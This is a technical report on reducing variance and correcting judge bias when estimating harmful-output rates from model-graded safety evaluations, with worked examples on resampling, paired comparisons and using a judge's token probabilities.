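# Variance reduction for harmful-output rates estimated from model-graded safety evaluations

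## What is estimated, and where the error comes from

A model-graded safety evaluation measures how often a language model produces harmful output. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of them written to elicit dangerous or abusive responses. A second language model, the judge, labels each response harmful or not harmful. The reported rate is the share of responses labeled harmful. One example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines a version in which judge models rate whether responses are unsafe in 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

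Using a model as the judge is cheap and has become the default way to grade open-ended text. Safety benchmarks for AI agents tend to assume that the judge's verdict is a reliable proxy for safety, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out. If that assumption fails, the reported rate is wrong on average. Even if it holds, the rate is noisy, because a rerun with new prompts and responses gives a different number.

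Variance reduction methods shrink this noise without simply collecting more data. Statisticians first developed most of them for surveys, disease screening and computer simulation. Careless use in a safety evaluation can produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Prompt, response, verdict

The reported rate varies by chance for three reasons. The evaluator tests only some of the prompts that could have been used. The tested model generates its responses by random sampling, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful response on the next. The judge is usually a language model that also samples its output, so it can return different verdicts on the same response. This last kind of variation is called judge randomness.

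Whether the prompts count as a random sample depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, which lets the analyst put an error bar on the model's underlying tendency and not just on its results for one list of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguish performance on the benchmark's own questions from performance across the wider universe of similar ones. The prompts are fixed for the first target and add no variance, but they can add a lot for the second. The formulas below assume the second target, which matters for most safety claims because deployed models receive prompts outside the benchmark.

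Judge error is separate from sampling noise. It is disagreement between the verdict and the reference label, which usually comes from a human. If a judge grades every chemistry answer that mentions chlorine as harmful, it will do the same on the ten-thousandth answer, and collecting five verdicts on each answer won't help. Sampling more prompts, responses and verdicts reduces the noise from the three draws but does not reduce this kind of error.

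*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that systematic offsets between judges, the persistent part of judge error, dominated the variance of benchmark scores at default settings on MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, and MindEval, a clinical one. The random components got smaller with more capable tested models and with multi-turn conversations, but the offsets did not. These offsets are measured relative to a panel of judges, so they can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares. In the AILuminate data, judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance in safety ratings, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. When an evaluator uses a single fixed judge, most of that variation becomes a constant shift in the reported rate and doesn't appear in the error bar, because nothing about the judge varies between runs.

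### The true rate and the judged rate

The true harmful rate, θ, is the probability that a response sampled as the evaluation specifies is harmful by the reference standard. The judged harmful rate, p, is the probability that the judge labels such a response harmful. Evaluators want to know θ, but the raw share of "harmful" verdicts estimates p.

Two properties of the judge connect the rates. Its sensitivity is the probability that it calls a truly harmful response harmful. Its false positive rate is the probability that it calls a harmless response harmful (specificity, a word common in medicine, is one minus this). A response can end up with a "harmful" verdict in only two ways. Either it is harmful and the judge catches it, which has probability θ × sensitivity, or it is harmless and the judge flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − θ) × false positive rate. The two cases can't overlap,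 so their probabilities add:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the same relation in terms of specificity in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Epidemiologists have used this relation for decades, with infected patients in place of harmful responses. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and derived the adjustment that later correction formulas for judges reuse.

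Subtracting θ from both sides shows where the gap comes from:

p − θ = (1 − θ) × false positive rate − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

The gap between the judged and true harmful-output rates is the share of all responses that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. When harmful responses are rare, almost every response is harmless and could be wrongly flagged, so even a judge with a low false positive rate can greatly overstate the harmful-output rate.

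This report compares methods using an example in which θ = 5% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The judge-only set has 10,000 responses with verdicts but no human labels, and a separate human-labelled set has 500 responses with both. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and measured judge errors vary a great deal between settings.

In an average batch of 10,000 responses, 500 are harmful, and the judge flags 450 of them as harmful. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless responses. That makes 925 flagged responses, so p = 9.25%, nearly double the true rate of 5%. Slightly more than half of the flagged responses are harmless.

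The size of the distortion depends on θ. With this judge, a model that never produced anything harmful would still score 5%. If developers retrained the example model and cut its true rate from 5% to 1%, the judged rate would fall only from 9.25% to 5.85%, so an 80% reduction would look like a reduction of about 37%. At θ = 33.3%, the misses and false alarms cancel and p equals θ. Above that point, the judged rate is lower than the true rate.

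### Bias, variance and two poor baselines

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number. To assess one, imagine running the whole evaluation again and again and applying the rule each time. The bias is the average of the results minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, in the same units as the rate itself. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it combines the two:

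mean squared error = bias² + variance

An unbiased estimator is not always the best choice. Rao (1992), in *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters*, a reprint of his 1945 paper, called the requirement of unbiasedness "particularly defective" because it rules out slightly biased estimates with much smaller variance that a practical person would prefer. Safety evaluators face an extreme form of this trade-off because they have a huge amount of biased data from the judge and only a little unbiased data from human labellers.

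A single verdict, coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n, which gives the standard error formula that Miller recommends for yes-or-no scores, √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.0839, so 10,000 verdicts have a standard error of 0.29 percentage points, while the bias is 4.25 points. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, would run from about 8.7% to 9.8%, far from the true 5%. Ten times as many responses would narrow it to roughly 9.1% to 9.4% but leave the bias unchanged.

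The alternative is to discard the verdicts and use only the 500 human labels. That estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.97 percentage points. A typical sample would contain 25 harmful responses and give a 95% interval from about 3.1% to 6.9%.

| Estimator | Average result | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rate, 10,000 verdicts | 9.25% | 4.25 points | 0.29 points | 4.26 points |
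| Human labels only, 500 responses | 5.00% | none | 0.97 points | 0.97 points |

By mean squared error, the 10,000 verdicts estimate the rate about as accurately as 26 human labels would. This comparison depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the false alarms would almost exactly offset the misses, the bias would shrink to less than 0.03 points, and the raw rate would be much more accurate than the estimate from the human labels. The evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these cases applies.

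Chen and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms. Using only the labelled set gives high variance, using only the judge-only set gives bias, and they ask how best to combine the two. Their analysis assumes that the evaluator picks responses for human labelling at random. If the evaluator sends the most alarming responses to the labellers instead, the plain average of the 500 labels is a biased estimate of θ, and the second line of the table no longer holds.

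### Splitting the variance

To reduce the variance one has to know which of the three draws produces it. The tool for this is the law of total variance. Let Y be any random quantity with finite variance, for instance a verdict, and let X be something that comes with it, for instance the prompt. Write m(X) for the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average of Y over all cases that share the same X. Then

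Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(m(X))

In words, the total variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages.

To prove this, we split the distance of Y from its overall mean into two steps, Y − E[Y] = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − E[Y]), then square and average. The squares of the two steps give the two terms on the right. The remaining term is twice the average of the product (Y − m(X)) × (m(X) − E[Y]). For any fixed X, the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero, because m(X) is by definition the average of Y for that X. So the product averages to zero for every X, and therefore overall.

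Applying the law twice, once for the prompt and once more for the response, cuts the variance of a verdict into three parts:

- the variance, across prompts, of the chance that the prompt leads to a "harmful" verdict;
- the variance, across responses to the same prompt, of the chance that the judge calls the response harmful, averaged over prompts;
- the variance of repeated verdicts on the same response, averaged over responses.

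In the running example these parts must sum to 0.0839, but p doesn't determine how that total is split between them. The choice of prompts would contribute nothing if every prompt had the same 9.25% chance of a "harmful" verdict, and everything if 9.25% of the prompts always led to one and the rest never did. If half the prompts never led to a "harmful" verdict and the other half did so 18.5% of the time, the group averages would be 0 and 0.185, their variance would be 0.0086, and the choice of prompts would contribute about a tenth of the total. All three evaluations would report the same rate with the same standard error, but any given method of variance reduction would affect them quite differently.

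Published measurements of how the variance splits between responses and judges are scarce, and they differ. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of office tasks graded by a fixed ensemble of three judge models, the variance from resampling responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from rerunning the judges, depending on the tested model. The paper recommends spending the budget on more responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) presents judge randomness as a much larger problem. Across repeated calls, 44.7% of the variance in the scores that judges gave to single answers was noise within a question, and 55.3% was a real difference between questions. Both results can be right, because an ensemble averages out some of its members' randomness and a whole-benchmark score averages out more, while the 44.7% applies to individual scores. Neither study measured harmfulness verdicts,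 so an evaluator who wants the split for a safety test would do best to measure it on that test. The wording of the judge's instructions is another possible source of variation, which *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) studies for the binary harmful-or-not decision.

### Averaging a conditional expectation

By the law of total variance, we can improve an estimator by replacing Y with its conditional mean m(X). The overall mean stays the same, because it equals the average of the group averages, weighted by how often each group occurs. The variance falls by E[Var(Y | X)], which is never negative and is positive whenever Y still varies once X is fixed.

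If a judge would call a response harmful on 30% of calls, a single verdict still records it as 0 or 1. If the evaluator knew this probability for every response and entered it instead of the verdict (0.3 in this case), judge randomness would add no noise to the reported rate. The rate's average would still be p, because conditioning preserves the mean, so the 4.25-point bias in the example would remain.

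Replacing a verdict with its conditional expectation helps only if the evaluator can compute that expectation or estimate it without bias. For example, the expectation conditional on nothing is p itself, which has zero variance as an estimator of p but is useless because p is unknown. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the variance inequality is useful for a variable T when one can explicitly compute the expectation given T.

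An unbiased estimate of m(X) can also be used in place of m(X). The average of K repeated verdicts on the same response is one such estimate, though it leaves 1/K of the variance from judge randomness. A biased estimate is worse, because the bias carries over to the final rate however large the sample is. If the substituted values are half a percentage point too high on average, the final rate will be too. In the example, that bias would exceed the entire standard error the evaluator wanted to reduce.

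### The Rao-Blackwell theorem

People often call this recipe Rao-Blackwellization, but the theorem behind the name gives a stronger guarantee. It conditions on a sufficient statistic, a summary T of the data such that, once T is fixed, the distribution of the data no longer depends on the unknown parameter. The conditional expectation of any estimator given T then doesn't depend on the parameter either, so the evaluator can always compute it from the data. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) notes that with an arbitrary T, the variance still can't go up, but the result may depend on the parameter being estimated.

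Rao showed in 1945 that if a sufficient statistic and an unbiased estimate both exist, the best unbiased estimate is a function of the sufficient statistic. In *Conditional Expectation and Unbiased Sequential Estimation*, Blackwell (1947) proved in general that taking a conditional expectation never increases variance, then applied this result to sufficient statistics.

Robert and Roberts (2021), in *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era*, trace the verb "Rao-Blackwellize" to Berkson in 1955. They trace its popularity to the 1990s, after Gelfand and Smith cited the theorem in 1990 to justify averaging conditional distributions in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods whose successive draws depend on one another. Geyer objected in 1994 that when draws are correlated, replacing each one with its own conditional expectation can strengthen the correlation and may increase the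 variance of their average. Blackwell's inequality still holds, because it applies to conditioning the whole estimator on one body of information, not to conditioning each term on different information. Geyer proposed "averaging a conditional expectation", a clearer name that hardly anyone adopted. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) likewise calls the usual name "less than apt", because the simulation technique does not use sufficiency. An evaluation avoids Geyer's problem if its prompts are drawn independently and each is conditioned on its own data.

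The confusion between the recipe and the theorem persists. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, presents the simulation methods as cases of conditioning on a sufficient statistic, while Robert and Roberts point out that simulation almost never involves sufficiency. Robert and Roberts have the better argument, since the judge's 30% chance of calling a response harmful is a conditional expectation that involves no sufficient statistic. Amini and colleagues get this distinction right but write that conditioning on a sufficient statistic yields the minimum-variance unbiased estimator. For that to follow, the statistic must also be complete, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains. Completeness means, roughly, that only one function of the statistic can be an unbiased estimator of a given quantity.

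Paxton illustrates the theorem with a coin, and the example also applies to verdicts. Suppose someone estimated p from only the first of the 10,000 verdicts. The estimate would be unbiased but very imprecise, with a variance of 0.0839. For independent verdicts with a common p, the total number of "harmful" verdicts is a sufficient statistic. Given a total of 925, every ordering is equally likely, so the chance that the first verdict was "harmful" is 925/10,000. The conditional expectation of the one-verdict estimator, given the total, is the raw judged rate, and its variance is 10,000 times smaller.

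The total is also a complete statistic, so the raw judged rate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator of p that uses only these verdicts, and no other calculation on them can improve on 0.29 points without introducing bias. A better estimate of p requires either information the verdicts don't contain, such as how close the judge came to the opposite verdict, or a different plan for sampling the responses. Estimating θ from p also requires some information about the judge's errors.

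## Sampling several answers to each prompt

An evaluator can change the sampling plan by giving each prompt to the tested model several times. Broadwater (2026) reports in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that safety benchmarks typically take a single response per prompt. Miller recommends drawing K answers to each prompt and averaging their scores, so that each prompt contributes a fraction instead of a single 0 or 1. The reported rate is the average of these fractions over the n prompts.

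Write B for the variance between prompts, meaning how much the chance of a "harmful" score differs from one prompt to the next. Write W for the mean variance within prompts, meaning how much the score varies between answers to the same prompt. Then

variance of the reported rate = (B + W/K) / n

This is the law of total variance again. Averaging K independent answers divides a prompt's own variance by K but doesn't change its expected score, so W shrinks and B stays. Each answer gets its own verdict, so W includes judge randomness as well as the randomness of the responses. (Asking the judge again about the same response would reduce only the judge's part.)

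Miller calculates the saving for a benchmark whose questions have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of these success rates, B, is 1/12. An answer to a question with success rate x has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across questions, so W is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because B is a third of the variance with one answer and extra answers don't reduce it.

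### A safety example

An even spread is unrealistic for a safety test, since a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests nearly every time and gives in often on a few. Suppose 90% of prompts yield a harmful answer with probability 1% and the other 10% do so with probability 41%. The average is 5%, the true rate in the running example. Assume for now that the labels are accurate. The two groups lie 4 points below and 36 points above the average, so

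B = 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144

W = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.0331

The sum is 0.0475, or 0.05 × 0.95, as it must be for a yes-or-no score.

| Answers per prompt | Variance per prompt, Miller's example | Variance per prompt, safety example | Reduction in the safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0475 | none |
| 2 | 0.1667 | 0.0310 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.1250 | 0.0227 | 52% |
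| 8 | 0.1042 | 0.0185 | 61% |
| No limit | 0.0833 | 0.0144 | 70% |

The savings are similar only because W is about twice B in both examples. The same 5% average could also occur with W = 0, in which case the extra answers would not reduce the variance, or with B = 0, in which case four answers to one prompt would reduce it as much as one answer to each of four prompts.

Real safety tests show variation within prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and had a judge label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0 (a setting for how random the sampling is), between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across five random seeds. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were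 unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses shared a label, and the compliance rate was 45.9%. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. The copyright requests closely resemble the 41% group in the example, though Larsen reports how many prompts changed label and doesn't estimate B and W.

Judge errors change these numbers. If the running example's judge makes its errors independently on each answer, the variance per prompt falls from 0.0839 at K = 1 to 0.0288 at K = 4, but the average stays at 9.25%. If the judge instead misreads every answer to certain prompts, its errors add to B, and extra answers can't reduce that noise.

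Extra answers don't raise the expected rate, because one answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate. Broadwater, who sampled about 225 safety prompts 20 to 100 times each, argues that shallow evaluation, with few answers per prompt, underestimates risk. This is true of the share of prompts that yield at least one harmful answer in K attempts, but not of the average rate. In the example, that share rises from 5% with one attempt to 12% with four and 26% with twenty.

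### Lowering the temperature instead

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely output, which removes W with less computation than sampling several answers. Miller advises against this because it can increase the variance between questions. If success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each question scores either 0 or 1 every time at temperature zero, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases, the average score changes too.

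If each response in the safety example came down to one choice between harm and refusal, the model would refuse every prompt at temperature zero, because the harm probabilities of 1% and 41% are both below half. The evaluation would then report a harm rate of 0% for a model that produces harm 5% of the time at its normal temperature.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Most of the noise in these comparisons came from the choice of questions at temperature 0.2 and from variation in the sampled answers at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

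### Why the answers can't be pooled

An evaluator with four answers to each of 2,500 prompts has 10,000 scores, but they aren't independent, because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. In the example, one harmful answer makes it likely that the prompt belongs to the 41% group, which raises the chance that the other three answers are harmful too. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes independent scores, so it isn't valid here with n = 10,000.

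Pooling gives the right average with the wrong standard error. With accurate labels, the pooled formula gives 0.22 percentage points, while the correct value is √(0.0227/2,500), or 0.30 points. A nominal 95% interval based on the pooled figure would contain the true rate only about 84% of the time. In general, the correct variance is the pooled variance multiplied by

1 + (K − 1) × B/(B + W)

With 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the pooled standard error would be too small by a factor of more than five. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt, then computing the standard error from the spread of those averages.

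The prompts themselves may also be related. Miller's examples include reading tests with several questions about one passage and a maths test that repeats each question in many languages. A safety evaluation has the same structure if it wraps each harmful request in twenty jailbreak templates. The clustered standard error handles this by adding a term for every pair of prompts in the same group:

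clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different prompts in one group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it, as if the benchmark had only about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the corrected standard error was only 1.10 times the uncorrected one.

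Prompts need clustering when the evaluator sampled the groups they belong to, for instance by drawing 200 requests and rewording each one twenty times. Hazard categories chosen in advance aren't clusters if the evaluator draws prompts independently within each category and makes no claim about other categories.

### Another prompt or another answer

If an answer to a new prompt takes the same resources as another answer to an old one, the new prompt reduces the variance more whenever B is above zero. With a fixed total of N answers and K answers per prompt, the number of prompts n is N/K, and the variance becomes (K × B + W)/N, which is smallest at K = 1. In the example, 10,000 answers give a standard error of 0.22 points when each has its own prompt and 0.30 points when every four share a prompt.

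Resampling therefore pays when new prompts are scarce or expensive, perhaps because experts write them or because finding a working attack takes a long search. Suppose a new prompt costs c times as much as one judged answer. Then n prompts with K answers each cost n(c + K). For a given budget, the variance is proportional to (B + W/K) × (c + K). Only two terms of that product depend on K, namely K × B and c × W/K, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

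K = √(c × W/B)

W/B is 2.3 in the safety example. If a prompt costs as much as ten answers, the best K is 4.8, so the evaluator should take five answers per prompt. Reaching the same precision with one answer per prompt would cost about 66% more. If a prompt costs as much as 100 answers, the best K is about 15.

To use this formula, the evaluator needs to estimate B and W from a pilot run with at least two answers per prompt. The estimate of W is the average of the sample variances within prompts. To estimate B, the evaluator subtracts W/K from the variance of the prompt averages, because averages of a few answers vary even when all prompts are equally difficult. When Wang omitted this correction in a test with five answers per question from the maths benchmark MATH500, the estimated question variance in model comparisons was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

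### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to compare two models, or one model before and after safety training. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can take the difference on each prompt and compute the standard error of those differences. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two models, the variance of the estimated difference is

(B₁ + B₂ − 2C + W₁/K + W₂/K) / n

C is the covariance between the models' harmful-output rates on the same prompt. When prompts that elicit harmful output from one model tend to elicit it from the other, C is positive and pairing reduces the variance without extra data. Pairing reduces the noise from the prompts, and it works best combined with averaging, which reduces the noise from the answers.

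Suppose safety training halves the rate on every prompt in the example, from 1% to 0.5% and from 41% to 20.5%. The overall rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. With 200 prompts per model, the standard errors of the difference are:

| | One answer per prompt | Eight answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 1.90 points | 1.11 points |
| Same prompts, paired | 1.70 points | 0.72 points |

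Pairing alone helps little here because the answers are so noisy. Using both methods takes the 2.5-point improvement from 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance, to 3.5.

Wang measured these components on real benchmarks, using question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang estimated the total variance of the difference and, where the data contained repeated answers, split it into variance from the questions and variance from the answers. The variance from the answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models analyzed separately with one answer per problem had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

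Wang's results page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), shows an even sharper contrast for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Unlimited answers per task would reduce the standard error of one model's score only from 2.2 to 1.8 points, but would reduce the standard error of a paired difference from 1.9 to 0.22 points. These figures are not corrected for clusters, although the page lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that may need it. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the reductions could be quite different for harmful outputs.

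In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used 200 harmful prompts to compare a small reasoning model with versions that had received further safety training. With a single answer per prompt, a version trained by reinforcement learning had an unsafe rate 3 percentage points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in a second. Both runs used temperature zero, yet at most one response in 100 was identical between them. The judge graded each of the second run's saved responses five times and gave the same verdict all five times in 98.67% of cases, so judge randomness can't explain much of the reversal.

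For their main results, Latif and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. They computed intervals by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together to preserve the pairing. The reinforcement-learning version's judged rate was now 0.2 points below the original's, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points below to 1.6 above. A version trained with a different method was 5.5 points below the original, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. The second result is good evidence of a lower judged rate on prompts like these, but weaker evidence of a lower true rate, because the same judge model also supplied the training reward.

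### When the prompt set is fixed

Sometimes the claim concerns only the listed prompts, as when a developer checks whether an update has stopped a known set of jailbreaks. B then drops out, and the variance of the reported rate is W/(nK), which approaches zero as K increases. Adding prompts can't replace sampling more answers here, because it would change the quantity being measured. Related prompts need no cluster correction, provided the model generates each answer independently.

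In the example with 2,500 prompts and four answers each, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points for the fixed list and 0.30 points for the wider population of prompts. The pooled formula gives 0.22 points, which is too large for the fixed list and too small for the wider population.

The developer can estimate W from how much the answers to each prompt vary. Rerunning the whole test a few times and taking the variance of the total scores is also valid, but far less reliable. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual answers.

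NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, warns that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not across the wider population of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answer to the same question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second is certainly better on that set. On a new set of 100 from the same source, either model's count could easily change by five, so the two-question lead is almost no evidence of which model is better in general.

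## Using the judge's probability of "harmful" in place of its verdict

Each extra answer in the previous section requires a new response and a new verdict, but an evaluator can remove the judge's randomness without collecting either. A judge that answers "harmful" or "harmless" computes a probability for each word and then draws one at random. The draw adds noise but no information about the response, so an evaluator who can see the probability of "harmful" can average that instead of the verdicts.

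Write V for the verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and R for the response together with its prompt. The probability that the judge calls this response harmful is

g(R) = P(V = 1 | R)

This is the conditional expectation of the verdict given the response. A yes-or-no quantity with probability g has variance g(1 − g), so the law of total variance becomes

p(1 − p) = E[g(1 − g)] + Var(g)

Averaging n values of g instead of n independent verdicts therefore reduces the variance of the reported rate by E[g(1 − g)]/n, to Var(g)/n. The expected value of the rate is still p.

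The method doesn't require independent responses, although independence simplifies the formula. Each verdict depends only on its own response, so the conditional expectation of the reported rate, given all the responses, is the average of the g values. Replacing the verdicts with g values therefore can't increase the variance, even when several responses share a prompt. With K responses per prompt, the replacement removes the judge's part of the within-prompt variance W and leaves the tested model's part.

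Miller recommends the same step for the tested model's own answers on tests with single-word answers. A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no work that applies Rao-Blackwellization by name to harmful-output rates. The version for judges follows from the general results above.

### The running example

The gain depends on how g varies between responses, and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate don't determine that variation. For example, the harmless responses might include a borderline group, such as frank medical advice or violent fiction, that the judge flags more than half the time.

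| Responses | Share | g | g(1 − g) | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 4.50 points |
| Borderline but harmless | 5% | 0.59 | 0.242 | 2.95 points |
| Plainly harmless | 90% | 0.02 | 0.020 | 1.80 points |

The contributions add up to 9.25%, as before. Replacing the verdict with g lowers the variance by the mean of g(1 − g), which is 0.0342, or 41% of the verdict's variance of 0.0839. The remaining variance is 0.0497, so the standard error for 10,000 responses falls from 0.29 to 0.22 percentage points. Matching that precision with verdicts would take about 16,900 responses. Slightly more than half of the reduction comes from the plainly harmless responses, because they make up 90% of the sample, even though their individual verdicts are almost certain.

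The evaluator has to compute the standard error from the spread of the g values. The yes-or-no formula √(p(1 − p)/n) would still give 0.29 points and hide the gain. Miller found this mistake in the Llama 3 technical report, which applied the formula to fractional scores, so its confidence intervals tended to be too wide.

A small pilot can show whether the method is worth using. Two independent verdicts on the same response disagree with probability 2g(1 − g), so half the disagreement rate estimates the variance that using g would remove. In the example, two verdicts would disagree on 6.8% of responses. The judge that Latif and colleagues used was much more consistent, with its five verdicts differing on only 1.33% of responses. Even if all of those had split three to two, using g would remove only about 0.004 from the variance per response, compared with 0.034 in the example.

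### A precise estimate of p

None of this moves the average toward the true rate, so the root mean squared error around θ stays at 4.26 points.

The judge's probability g would be more accurate than its yes-or-no verdict if the judge were perfectly calibrated, meaning that among responses with g = 0.3, exactly 30% were harmful, and likewise for every other value. The average of g would then equal θ. The judge in the example is not calibrated, since it gives g = 0.59 to a group that contains no harmful responses.

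Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested a commercial judge called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, against human labels. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a judge's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.014. The error was 0.049 for Llama-Guard-3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, both open safety classifiers. Yet Jev gave 30 of 267 harmful responses a probability of harm of 7% or less. Averaging g would count those 30 as at most 2.1, so it would recover almost none of the harmful responses that the verdicts miss.

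Calibration also depends on how common harm is. If 30% of the responses with g = 0.3 are harmful, the judge is calibrated at that score. If a new test contains ten times as many harmless responses of the same kind, only 4% of the group will be harmful, but the judge will still output 0.3. A judge calibrated on a set with many harmful responses can therefore overstate the rate for a model that rarely produces them.

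### Reading g from the verdict token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary before choosing one. If the judge's instructions make it answer with a single word, the evaluator can read g at that position:

g = probability of all "harmful" tokens / probability of all "harmful" and "harmless" tokens

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses this formula with YES and NO as the verdicts, for models that check their own answers to maths problems. The division matters because the judge always gives some probability to tokens that are neither verdict. Dividing gives the right g if the evaluator would have repeated the call until the judge produced a valid verdict. If the evaluator's code instead counts an unreadable verdict as harmless, the numerator alone is the right value.

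The evaluator has to include every spelling of a verdict, such as those with or without a capital letter or a leading space. Matching by prefix, however, includes too many tokens. In the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens that a naive rule would count as NO, among them " not" and " November". Commercial services typically return only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include either verdict. In those cases, Gulati and Wunder entered a probability of 0.5. This happened on at most 7 of 4,883 answers, so it could shift an average by no more than 0.07 percentage points.

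Neither problem changed their AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, by more than about 0.001. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this is weak evidence that a reported rate would also change little. Squaring every g, for example, would leave AUROC unchanged but cut the rate in the running example from 9.25% to 5.8%.

Suppose the judge splits its 0.59 probability of "harmful" on borderline responses into 0.45 for "HARMFUL" and 0.14 for "Harmful", and the evaluator counts only the all-capitals version. The score for those responses then falls to 0.45/(1 − 0.14) = 0.52, and the reported rate drops by 0.33 percentage points. The order of the three groups stays the same, but the bias is larger than the standard error.

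Normalizing incorrectly does far more damage. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) average a judge's score over its token probabilities and note that these must sum to one. Their printed formula exponentiates the probabilities before dividing by the total. The accompanying text describes converting them to logits first, and if that means taking logarithms, the exponential undoes it. Applied literally to two verdicts, the formula turns a g of 0.02 into 0.28 and a g of 0.90 into 0.69. The estimated harmful rate in the running example would then be 31%.

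An evaluator can catch errors of that size by also sampling one verdict per response and comparing the averages. These should differ only because of judge randomness, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.18 points in the example. A gap of more than 0.4 points would mean that the g values don't match the judge's behaviour, but this check would often miss the spelling mistake above.

### Temperature and rounding

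The probabilities also have to be computed at the same temperature the judge would use to draw its verdicts. With two possible verdicts, temperature 0.5 squares the odds of "harmful", which pushes every g away from one half. In the example, an average of 8.3% of verdicts drawn at that temperature are "harmful". An evaluator who replaced them with probabilities computed at temperature 1 would report 9.25%, about four standard errors higher.

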